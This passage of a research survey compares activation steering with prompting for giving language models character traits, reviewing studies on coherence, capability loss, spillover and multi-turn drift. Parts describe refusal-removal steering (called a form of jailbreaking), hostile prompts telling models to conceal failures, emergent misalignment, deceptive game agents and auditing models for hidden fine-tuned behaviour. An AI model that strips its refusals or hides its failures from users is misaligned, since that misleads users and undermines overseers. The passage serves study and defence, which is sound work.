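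Another weakness is the choice of layer. All single-layer methods acted at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% of the way through the 9B model. The prompt-imitating method, which Yang and colleagues ran both at layer 20 alone and at every layer, shows how much this could matter. In the 2B model, the single-layer version gained 0.78 on the concept and lost 0.38 in fluency, while the all-layer version gained 1.31 and lost 0.07. The two versions were much closer in the 9B model. Layer 20 may be a poor place to steer the 2B model, in which case difference-of-means steering would do better there at another layer.

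Each method also had to use a single strength for all concepts, which handicaps steering if some concepts need a lower strength than others. A developer working on one trait would tune the strength for that trait.

The composite's equal weights are easier to defend. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked how often some method had both a stronger effect than the tailored prompt and a smaller composite. This never happened when the weights were nearly equal, but when a few measures carried most of the weight, it happened in 11% of draws for the 2B model and 8% for the 9B model. So a developer who cares about only one or two side effects might find a steering method that beats prompting on both effect strength and those side effects.

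However, this is a modest test for prompting to pass. The setting with the strongest effect in the benchmark would also pass, no matter how much damage it did, because nothing could beat it on effect. The direct comparison, in which the prompt won on every rating, is stronger evidence against difference-of-means steering.

### The case for adjustable strength

Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering, because developers can adjust a coefficient in small steps, which they can't do with a prompt. Some of the trained steering methods can produce a stronger effect than the tailored prompt, if the developer will accept the side effects.

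At low strengths, a few methods improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the vector in the 2B model removed the MMLU gains or turned them into losses, so the gains depended on the vector's direction and weren't just the effect of any small perturbation.

SteerScope doesn't show that prompts are all-or-nothing, because Yang and colleagues tested only one version of each prompt and never asked for a little or a lot of the concept. Their two prompts already differ in strength. In the 9B model, the fixed prompt, which tells the model to include the concept even if it makes no sense, raised the concept score in English by 1.45. This was more than any steering method gained at its chosen setting, though the prompt also lowered relevance by 0.51. A fair comparison with a steering coefficient would need a series of prompts with graded wording, which SteerScope doesn't include.

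### Traits during exam questions

Sprejer and colleagues tested behaviours closer to character traits. Their 14 targets include humour, empathy, confidence and being misleading. They compared Goodfire's Auto Steer with a prompt that just asked for the behaviour. The model had to show the behaviour while reasoning through MMLU questions, and GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence, each out of 5.

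| Method | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

The prompt did not harm performance, but it had very little effect on behaviour, especially in the 70B model. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance. That is right for anyone who needs correct answers, but a prompt that moves the behaviour score by 0.02 barely changes the behaviour. A more carefully written prompt might have had a larger effect.

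Results differed widely between targets, which the averages don't show. Answers to exam questions are already formal and analytical, so they scored 4.9 for "professional" before any steering and could hardly score higher. Humour and emotion started near 1, and Auto Steer typically raised such traits to between 4 and 5. Accuracy also fell most among the emotional and creative targets. In the 8B model, steering towards an educational tone cut accuracy to 24.7%, about chance level, while steering towards persuasiveness left it at 61.4%. In the 70B model, steering towards a motivational tone cut accuracy to 36.3%.

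Adding the prompt to Auto Steer improved accuracy, coherence and behaviour scores in the 8B model compared with Auto Steer alone. In the 70B model, it improved accuracy and coherence but lowered the behaviour score. Much of the damage from steering remained in both models, but anyone who steers this way should probably also prompt for the trait.

Coherence and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.30 in both models. Sprejer and colleagues take this as evidence that steering disrupts the model's reasoning and not only its prose. But part of the correlation could come from their scoring, which marked answers without the required tag as wrong.

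### Spillover onto social behaviour, politics and morality

General benchmarks are a weak test of whether steering one part of a model's character disturbs another. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using 18 datasets. It steered the models to remove refusals or to reduce hallucination or social bias, then measured the effects on the other behaviors the datasets covered. It had no prompting baseline, so its results can't show whether prompting would have caused less spillover.

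The best layer and coefficient for each target were chosen on separate validation questions. Any setting that shifted the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1 was discarded. The results therefore cover only settings that passed this check for side effects. Without it, spillover from steering refusals or hallucination often more than doubled.

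Spillover here is the root mean square of the changes on the unrelated datasets, which gives large changes extra weight. For example, four changes of 0, 0, 0 and 20 points give a spillover of 10, twice their ordinary average. The table gives spillover in percentage points, combined over methods and models.

| Aim of steering | Social behaviour | Moral judgement | Honesty and truthfulness | Reasoning |
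|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals | 12.9 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Reduce hallucination | 4.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Reduce bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

"Social behaviour" here covers sycophancy, favouring a company's products, claiming human qualities and trying to keep the user talking. The largest single deterioration was 76% in this group and 26% in moral judgement, though changes this large were far from typical. Of 990 changes on unrelated datasets, 515 were harmful and 343 beneficial. The harmful changes were also larger, accounting for 84% of the sum of squared changes.

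Removing refusals is a form of jailbreaking, so it is a poor proxy for steering towards warmth or optimism. A model that can't refuse may also go along with prompts designed to elicit flattery, so some of the 12.9 points could come from the intended loss of refusals. The lower rows are a better guide to steering for benign purposes.

Steering meant to improve a model also had unexpected side effects. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. The abstract of *SteeringSafety* on the conference's website gives 21% and 19%, so the sizes are uncertain, but the shifts go in opposite directions in both versions. In an extra experiment, Siu and colleagues steered Llama towards better moral judgement, which improved by up to 21.2%, but two of the methods also made the model more biased.

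Llama gave no valid answer 67% of the time when asked to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two options instead. The political shifts therefore show which opinion the model leaned towards, though it might not have stated either one in a conversation.

Reasoning scores hardly changed, but the two main reasoning tests were multiple-choice with one-token answers, so, like MMLU, they can't detect damage to written reasoning. A third test used long documents, but the unsteered Llama scored only 26.1% on it, barely above guessing, so the score had little room to fall.

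Siu and colleagues conclude that spillover depends on the combination of method, model and target. Some of the variation between models may come from the dose. They scaled every vector to length 1 and tried coefficients no larger than 3. Given the residual-stream lengths Bhandari and Wade measured, a coefficient of 3 is a relative dose of about 0.32 in Llama but 0.01 in Qwen. That could explain why adding a vector reduced invented facts in Llama and did almost nothing in Qwen. Dose can't explain all the variation, because two of the five methods remove a direction from the activations and so have no coefficient, yet their effects also differed between models. Removing refusals badly damaged Llama's moral judgement but barely affected Qwen's.

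Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the kind they wanted to change. For refusals, this matched the full effect of unfiltered steering, with roughly the spillover of filtered steering. It worked poorly for bias because prompts about bias looked too much like ordinary ones, so steering was also applied to ordinary prompts. A character trait would be even harder to confine this way, since a developer usually wants it in every conversation.

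## Coherence and capability in open-ended and multi-turn conversation

SteerScope and most of the other tests stop after one answer, but people usually have longer conversations with chatbots. At each turn, a steered model's input includes its own earlier replies, and the model normally reuses saved activations from them, which still carry the steering. Damage in one reply can therefore affect the next.

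If each reply had a 5% chance of starting a repetitive loop and the model never recovered, 95% of replies would be intact in a single-turn test, but only about 36% of conversations would still be intact after 20 turns. One-token multiple-choice tests can miss such loops completely.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos and colleagues held 30 conversations of 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, steering it towards topics such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation. With difference-of-means steering, about half of the replies expressed the topic at both the start and the end of the conversations, but the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13%. They had tuned the steering on the first reply, without accounting for damage that appeared later.

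The experiment also tested a cleaned-up vector, made by subtracting the average activation over all topics from each topic's mean activation, then keeping only the directions along which that topic's examples varied more than the others'. With this vector, the share of fluent replies fell only from 98% to 83%, and nearly all replies stayed on topic. Some of the damage from ordinary steering therefore seems to come from unrelated material in the vector. A system prompt kept every reply fluent, but the share on topic fell from 91% to 71%. The experiment tested topics rather than character traits, and covered only one model.

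### Honesty and compassion under hostile prompts

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, by Herbster and colleagues, has the most detailed tests of character traits in conversation. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B hostile system prompts, then tried to restore good behaviour by steering.

In Herbster and colleagues' honesty scenarios, the system prompt gave the model a role, described a failure it had committed earlier, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and ended by telling it to deflect. The affected user then asked about the failure. An otherwise identical prompt told the model to report truthfully. In the compassion scenarios, people described emotional difficulties to a model whose prompt told it to be dismissive. Herbster and colleagues extracted each vector from 50 training scenarios, then tested the honesty vector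 on 112 new scenarios and the compassion vector on 40.

The judge was OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. When scoring honesty, it received a statement of what the model should disclose, so it could penalise omissions as well as lies. The coherence score covered fluency, structure, grammar and relevance.

Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and coefficient that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence at or above 90% of the same model's score with a good system prompt. The prompted model usually scored about 95, so a steered model could score nine points lower and still qualify. They appear to have used the same prompts to choose settings and report scores, which would slightly inflate the results.

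### Three ways to move a token

All three methods start with a classifier trained to distinguish good responses from bad ones by their average activations. It supplies a direction $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ of length 1 and a decision boundary $m$. On Llama, the direction was close to the ordinary difference of means, with average cosine similarities of 0.94 for honesty and 0.99 for compassion. For honesty on Qwen, the cosine similarity was only 0.80.

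A token's projection on this direction is $\rho=\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}}$. The first method, a fixed push, is ordinary steering with a rescaled vector:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\Delta\mu\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the gap between the average projections of honest and dishonest responses, so a coefficient of 1 moves a token by that gap.

The other two methods act only on tokens below the boundary, where $\rho<m$. One moves each of them to the same target:

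$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+(s-\rho)\,\hat{\mathbf{v}},\qquad s=\mu^{+}+\alpha\sigma^{+}$$

where $\mu^{+}$ and $\sigma^{+}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest responses' projections. The mirror method reflects the token across the boundary:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

A coefficient of 1 gives a true reflection, and a larger one overshoots. Activation capping also leaves most tokens unchanged, because it limits a projection only when the projection leaves a normal range.

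In a made-up case, dishonest responses average 0, honest ones average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the boundary is at 5. A token starts at 2, and each method uses a coefficient of 1. The fixed push moves it to 12, the target method to 10.5 and the mirror method to 8.

The coefficients chosen for honesty on Llama were much larger: 4 for the fixed push, 36 for the target method and 4 for the mirror method. In the same made-up case, they would have these effects:

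| Projection before steering | After fixed push | After target method | After mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 28 | 26 |
| 4.5 | 44.5 | 28 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 47 | 7 | 7 |

The token at 7 is on the honest side, and only the fixed push moves it. The token at 4.5 is just on the dishonest side. The mirror method moves it by 4, while the target method moves it by 23.5, nearly as far as it moves a thoroughly dishonest token.

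### Recovery of the two traits

Each cell gives the trait score, then the coherence score.

| Condition | Honesty, Llama | Compassion, Llama | Honesty, Qwen | Compassion, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, unsteered | 93 / 95 | 81 / 94 | 94 / 95 | 83 / 95 |
| Hostile prompt, unsteered | 24 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 31 / 94 | 20 / 91 |
| Hostile prompt, fixed push | 75 / 89 | 78 / 87 | 80 / 93 | 71 / 95 |
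| Hostile prompt, target method | 77 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 66 / 92 | 77 / 95 |
| Hostile prompt, mirror method | 62 / 89 | 71 / 95 | 54 / 93 | 78 / 95 |

Compassion recovered almost fully on both models. Honesty recovered less, especially with the mirror method, which restored 23 of the 63 points the hostile prompt had removed on Qwen. For honesty, that method used the largest coefficient tested on both models, so a larger one might have restored more.

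These scores come from steering every token, including the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens the model generated, as the persona-vector method does, honesty on Llama reached just 38 to 42. Much of the recovery may therefore come from changing how the model processes the hostile instructions. Persona vectors applied only to the response might work less well against such prompts.

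### Losses on three benchmarks

Herbster and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups, and a judge grades the answers from 1 to 10. In the version of AlpacaEval they used, a judge chose between the steered and unsteered models' answers, so a length-corrected win rate of 50% meant no loss.

Unsteered Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU. These are the losses in percentage points at the chosen settings:

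| Method | Honesty steering | Compassion steering |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed push | about 13 | about 7 |
| Target method | 16.4 | 3.9 |
| Mirror method | 3.3 | 0.1 |

Llama's results on the other two benchmarks were similar. The fixed push lowered both scores, while the mirror method kept them close to those of the unsteered model. The target method did well under compassion steering, but its scores on both benchmarks fell under honesty steering.

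The target method loses 16 points because of where ordinary text lies on Llama's honesty direction. Tokens from MMLU questions and everyday requests fall below or near the boundary, although nothing about them is dishonest. The target method moves them far into the honest range, as it does with the token at 4.5 in the made-up example. The mirror method moves tokens near the boundary only slightly, so the misplaced boundary lowers its score much less.

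On Qwen, the target method lost only about 0.6 points on MMLU under honesty steering. Herbster and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem lies in Llama's boundary rather than in the method. That is plausible, but the boundary is part of the method. The classifier learned it from honest and dishonest accounts of failures, and that training doesn't determine which side of it a chemistry question will fall on. Before trusting this method, a developer would have to run ordinary prompts through each new model and count the tokens below the boundary.

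The AlpacaEval figures are clearer for a third trait, civility. Herbster and colleagues told Llama to insult people, then steered it back towards civility. At a coefficient of 3, the fixed push raised the civility score from 19.6 to 85.0 with a coherence score of 90.5, but its AlpacaEval win rate was 6%. The target method's win rate stayed between 44% and 51% across its range of coefficients, and the mirror method's between 49% and 53%.

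The civility scores come from layer 26 and the win rates from layer 29, so they don't describe exactly the same setting. Even so, a win rate of 6% is a reason for caution about the 90% coherence rule, because a response can be grammatical and relevant but still much worse than the unsteered model's.

### Repetition across turns

In the conversation tests, a steered copy of the model played the assistant under a hostile prompt, and an unsteered copy played the user. The honesty test had 20 five-turn scenarios, some based on real scandals such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The user asked about a different concealed fact at each turn. The compassion test had 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user in distress.

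To measure repetition between turns, Herbster and colleagues tracked the share of sentences very similar in meaning to one from an earlier turn and the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared. Both measures tend to rise in any conversation as the history grows, so the comparison with unsteered models matters more than the rise itself.

All three methods kept the restored trait throughout the conversations on Llama. The fixed push caused the most repetition and the mirror method the least. In the honesty conversations, coherence scores stayed high under all three methods despite these differences, so a coherence judge can miss repetition between turns.

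Ten turns of compassion steering did more damage than five turns of honesty steering. Under the fixed push, coherence declined and the share of four-word sequences repeated within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18%. Repetition rose less under the target method and stayed stable under the mirror method. Five turns may be too few to show the same decline for honesty.

In one example, Izawa and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to be humorous, asked it how to recycle household items, and strengthened the humour vector. At a coefficient of 1, the answer scored 91.2 for humour and 45.6 for coherence. At 2.5, the answer degenerated into repetitions of the word "like" and its coherence score fell to 0.3, though the judge still gave it 55.9 for humour.

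### One honesty vector in other settings

Herbster and colleagues tested the same honesty vector on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. They did this because the vector was extracted from confessions of workplace failures and might work only on those.

| Method | Honesty on MASK, Llama | Honesty on MASK, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 53.6% | 63.2% |
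| Fixed push | 77.1% | 78.8% |
| Target method | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Mirror method | 75.5% | 76.0% |

In both models, the vector clearly affects more than the situation it came from. The fixed push works about as well as the selective methods here, so the wider effect doesn't depend on choosing which tokens to steer.

In a harder test, Herbster and colleagues used the vector from the original Llama to steer a version whose weights fine-tuning had changed. They had fine-tuned it on risky financial data to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

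| Model | Honesty on MASK | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0% | 98.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 46.2% | 40.7% | 45.2 |
| Fine-tuned, target method | 79.4% | 24.2% | 60.9 |
| Fine-tuned, mirror method | 74.6% | 20.8% | 60.6 |

Steering made the fine-tuned model more honest than the original but removed only about half of the misaligned answers. Honesty is one part of good behaviour, and a model can give reckless advice without being dishonest.

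Herbster and colleagues found that the honesty vector extracted before fine-tuning still works afterwards. They conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but the result doesn't establish this, because quite different vectors can produce similar behaviour. The finding is still useful because a developer could extract a vector from a trusted model and keep using it after fine-tuning.

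Herbster and colleagues also steered the impostors in a version of the social deduction game Among Us, where impostors win by deceiving their crewmates. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. They attribute this to honesty because they found that neither method measurably reduces capability, but their MMLU results contradict that for the target method. Some of the impostors steered with that method may have lost because they played badly, so the mirror method's 80% is better evidence that honesty made the difference.

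In AuditBench, an investigating agent tries to discover behaviour that fine-tuning has taught a model to hide. The agent succeeded in 83% to 91% of cases when it could steer the model with the honesty vector, and in 42% to 44% without steering. Loss of capability matters less in this setting, because the investigator only needs the steered model to reveal the hidden behaviour.

### Steering selected attention heads

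Izawa and colleagues chose which attention heads to steer, rather than which tokens. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so researchers can extract a persona vector for each head and add it there. They ranked the heads by the dot product between each head's contribution and the whole layer's persona vector. In each model, the same three heads ranked highest for nearly every trait: heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, and heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. For hallucination in Qwen, they used three heads in layer 19 instead.

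To check that the heads mattered, they prompted Qwen to show a trait and then set the outputs of the top heads in a few layers to zero. The trait score fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU held steady. Zeroing random heads did not lower the trait score.

The table compares steering the residual stream at the end of the layer with steering only the heads. Each score is the average control a method achieved at coherence levels of 80 and above, and higher is better for both strengthening and suppressing a trait. This score is generally stricter than the one used for the earlier humour figures.

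| Trait | Strengthening, Qwen | Strengthening, Llama | Suppressing, Qwen | Suppressing, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 2.0 → 2.3 | 2.6 → 6.1 | 98.6 → 100.0 | 42.5 → 99.8 |
| Sycophancy | 9.6 → 31.5 | 19.1 → 23.0 | 73.2 → 90.1 | 42.2 → 90.6 |
| Hallucination | 26.0 → 59.8 | 27.3 → 25.6 | 33.6 → 62.6 | 13.7 → 89.2 |
| Humour | 10.7 → 40.8 | 5.5 → 47.1 | 73.3 → 100.0 | 63.9 → 100.0 |
| Passion | 90.0 → 92.8 | 83.4 → 93.1 | 59.5 → 73.5 | 49.4 → 72.0 |
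| "Loser" | 3.6 → 9.5 | 10.9 → 23.2 | 93.7 → 99.6 | 80.9 → 99.4 |

*The first number in each cell is for the residual stream, the second for the heads.*

The heads helped most with suppression in Llama. Neither method could make the models noticeably evil while keeping their text coherent, but both easily strengthened passion. How much coherence the models lose thus depends on the trait as well as the method.

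Part of the advantage in Llama may come from the choice of layer. Izawa and colleagues seem to have steered the residual stream at layer 14, where the heads are, although Chen's team had found layer 16 most effective. Except for hallucination, the Qwen comparison avoids this problem because both teams favour layer 20.

The hallucination results are also harder to interpret because the coherence judge's instructions reserve the top score for answers with no hallucinations. Making a model hallucinate therefore lowers its coherence score almost by definition. Three people agreed with the judge on 91.7% of coherence comparisons, but each pair contrasted a score above 80 with one between 10 and 30, so this agreement doesn't show whether the judge can distinguish a score of 80 from one of 90.

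When Izawa and colleagues strengthened harmful traits, steering attention heads sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the residual stream did. A developer who measured only coherence would miss this difference.

### Costs that remain with selective steering

Selective steering avoids some of the capability loss. In the clearest case, compassion on Qwen, the mirror method reached a higher trait score than the fixed push (78 against 71) with a smaller loss on MMLU. The selection adds almost no computing time. Herbster and colleagues measured about 61 milliseconds per token on Llama with or without any of the methods.

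On Qwen, the mirror method restored far less honesty than the fixed push (54 against 80), and the MMLU damage that Herbster and colleagues report at the chosen settings is for compassion, not honesty. On Llama, the mirror method had a smaller loss but also a smaller gain. Comparing the methods at equal honesty would show how much of the smaller loss comes from selecting tokens and how much from steering less.

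*GAPS* (2026) compares methods at equal capability loss. At each step, its gates change only the individual activation values that look more typical of the unwanted concept. At matched capability loss, this lowered the toxicity of Google's Gemma-3 from 6.52% to 0.48%. Toxicity is easier to locate in particular words than most character traits are, so the gain may be smaller for a trait like warmth.

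Gates can also activate when they shouldn't. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which steers models away from harmful requests, found that a gate based on a single layer activated on nearly all inputs in Qwen2.5, including harmless ones. Combining evidence from all layers made the gate more precise. As with Llama's honesty boundary, a gate that works on one model can misfire on another.

An adaptive method may also appear to do less damage simply because it steers less overall. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) partly controls for this by fixing the coefficient for each model and task, so that methods differ only in which tokens they steer, and by including a gate that turns steering on at random. If a selective gate does no better than the random one, it helps only by steering less often.

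Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, tested an adaptive method in ten-turn conversations about personal decisions, such as whether to leave a stable job. They steered the assistant towards either security or self-direction, while a second model played a user who favoured the opposite value. The adaptive method replaces the coefficient with

$$\alpha'=\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{\,\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}}}$$

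so a token that already points along the vector receives a weaker push. The table gives average coherence scores.

| Assistant | Unsteered | Fixed, towards self-direction | Fixed, towards security | Adaptive, towards security | Prompted towards security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.5 | 86.0 | 21.5 | 35.2 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.9 | 89.8 | 28.4 | 60.7 | 92.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.1 | 93.1 | 77.8 | 87.0 | 92.9 |

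The text stayed fluent when steered in one direction but got stuck repeating itself when steered in the other. The adaptive method reduced this damage without preventing it, and since $\alpha'$ is always below $\alpha$, some of the improvement must come from weaker steering. On a second pair of values, universalism and power, fixed steering made Qwen less coherent when it favoured power, but made both Llama models less coherent when it favoured universalism. Developers therefore can't assume that a direction that preserves coherence in one model will do so in another.

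The losses may be larger than necessary. Liscio and colleagues appear to have steered at the layers where their value classifier worked best, layer 30 of 32 in the smaller Llama and layer 76 of 80 in the larger, but Herbster and colleagues found that very late layers responded poorly to steering. Liscio and colleagues also didn't test the target or mirror methods, which leave tokens beyond the boundary unchanged.

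System prompts kept the conversations fluent, but their effect often faded. When the prompt and the user both promoted power, Llama-3.1-8B's responses shifted towards power for three or four turns, then drifted back to favouring universalism by the seventh. A developer reading the transcripts would notice a loop immediately, but would have to measure the value at every turn to notice this drift.

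## Surveys of other traits and of combined traits

Most steering studies cover only a few traits, such as the three in Anthropic's work, Raj's seven behaviours, or honesty and compassion. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tests 53 traits. It applies the persona-vector method to Qwen3-8B and to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to find which traits each model shows by default and which it shows only when steered.

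The traits come from four domains. Seventeen describe how a therapist might behave, such as showing empathy or offering reassurance too early. Nineteen are generic, including evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour and sarcasm. Eight, such as patience, describe a primary-school teacher, and nine, such as resourcefulness, describe an AI agent at work.

### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

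Zeng and colleagues added each vector at five to seven layers, with coefficients from 0 to 2.5, and had gpt-oss-20b score the answers from 0 to 100. A trait's gain is the rise in its score between coefficients of 0 and 2.5, averaged over the layers:

$$\Delta_t=\frac{1}{|L_t|}\sum_{\ell\in L_t}\bigl(s_{t,\ell}(2.5)-s_{t,\ell}(0)\bigr)$$

Here $s_{t,\ell}(\alpha)$ is the average score for trait $t$ when the vector acts at layer $\ell$ with coefficient $\alpha$, and $L_t$ is the set of layers. The label depends on this gain and the unsteered score.

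| Label | Unsteered score | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more, with an upward trend at one layer or more |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable vector |

Hallucination in Qwen3-8B, for example, rose by 38.6 points. On a 100-point scale it must have started at 61.4 or lower, so it counts as steerable. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b started at 76.0 and rose by 10.3. This fits none of the three definitions, but Zeng and colleagues counted it as steerable.

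These are the counts of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order:

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B | Average gain | gpt-oss-20b | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| Generic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Teacher | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

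The generic counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the standard extraction procedure failed for evil.

The two models' results are very similar in three of the four domains. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the therapist traits as desirable, and these included all six natural therapist traits. The models differ on the generic traits, of which 16 are steerable in Qwen3-8B and only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. The models come from different companies and differ in size and training, so the survey can't show which of these differences explains the gap.

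The exact counts depend on the gain cutoff. Moving it to 5 or 15 changed as many as ten labels in each model, while moving the baseline cutoff to 65 or 75 changed none. The overall pattern held under both changes.

### How typical the three best-known traits are

Hyperbole had the largest gain in both Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and most of the other top traits were exaggerated or undesirable styles. Hallucination had the fourth-largest gain in Qwen3-8B, nearly twice the average for generic traits. Sycophancy had the fourth-largest gain in gpt-oss-20b, at 32.7 points, almost three times the generic average. Both hallucination and sycophancy were steerable in both models. Evil was steerable in Qwen3-8B, but its gain was not among the five largest.

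Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. They steered 50 behaviours and compared each with a short prompt that told the model whom to be. Steering gained most over prompting on hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy, with a gain of more than 60 points on hallucination. Part of that gain may reflect a weak prompt, because steering has a lot of room to do better if the model declines to make things up when asked.

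Sycophancy and hallucination therefore look unusually easy to strengthen, and results for them probably overstate how well the recipe works on an average trait. Results for evil are less predictable because they depend on whether the recipe can produce any examples despite a model's safety training.

Steering worked less well on characters that require knowledge. For public figures such as Marie Curie, Bas and Novak report an average trait score of 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with the prompt. For types such as pirates and vegans, the scores were 67.1 and 88.7. Personality traits scored 90.8 with steering and 87.9 with the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the same study's coefficient sweep, where personality traits rank below the pirates and vegans.

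Bas and Novak also found that steering produced worse text than prompting. Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and at least 78.6 for prompted answers. The steered averages seem to include very strong steering, since Bas and Novak tested coefficients up to 20 and coherence approached zero at the top of that range. A developer who tuned the coefficient for one trait should lose less text quality.

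### Traits that start near the top of the scale

A trait that scores 91 without steering can gain at most 9 points, so it counts as natural however good its vector is. Zeng and colleagues found that the unsteered score, together with whether the model would produce examples at all, predicted the label for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. They recommend using these two measures as a quick screening test, because a full sweep can take more than 12 hours of GPU time per trait. But their finding also means that the labels mostly describe the models' defaults and contain little information about the vectors.

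Some high scores may come from how the questions are written. A typical question for an agent trait describes a stalled task and asks how the model would proceed, and almost any helpful answer will sound resourceful. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) instead measured what a model did when it had tools. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user and none ran code. With an autonomy vector, 5% were questions and 48% ran code. Autonomy was natural in both of Zeng's models, but this model showed little of it before steering.

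Zeng and colleagues tested only positive coefficients, so they couldn't tell whether a natural trait can be weakened. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both directions in Qwen2.5-7B. They applied the persona-vector method to the Big Five, the dimensions psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each dimension had one vector for its high end and one for its low end. The table gives trait scores for seven of the ten vectors.

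| Vector | Coefficient −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Adding the calm vector has no effect, which would make calm a natural trait by Zeng's definition, but subtracting it lowers the score by 41 points. A natural trait can therefore be very steerable in the direction where the score has room to change.

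Averaging over layers can also hide a vector that works well at one layer. At a coefficient of 1, Feng's careless vector raised the score to 84.4 at layer 20 but to no more than 17.5 at the other four layers tested. Its average gain would be 23 points, although its best gain was 82. The solitary vector would average only 6 points at the same coefficient, low enough to count as intractable, although it gained 15 at layer 20.

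### Missing controls in the 53-trait survey

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test random vectors of matching length, so some of the gains could come from disrupting the model in general. This is a bigger concern for hallucination than for sarcasm, because a disrupted model is likely to make factual errors but unlikely to produce sarcasm.

The main scores also came from gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under study. Its ratings followed the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's for evil, hallucination and sycophancy in a third model, Qwen2.5-7B. This agreement supports using gpt-oss-20b to rate other models' answers, but doesn't rule out a bias towards its own.

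Zeng and colleagues included a coherence prompt in their judging set-up but report no coherence scores, and they ran no capability benchmarks. The missing coherence scores are the biggest gap for readers interested in how much steering degrades a model. Trait scores can't replace them, because broken text can still get a fairly high trait score, as in Izawa's humour example. Text breaking down in this way might also explain some of the losses in Zeng's survey, such as the 27.4-point drop in gpt-oss-20b's humour score when it was steered *towards* humour.

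### Big Five vectors on a personality test and on MMLU

Feng and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly. Three human experts rated 200 of the steered and unsteered answers, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.91 on average. The pattern in the table also held with two other judge models.

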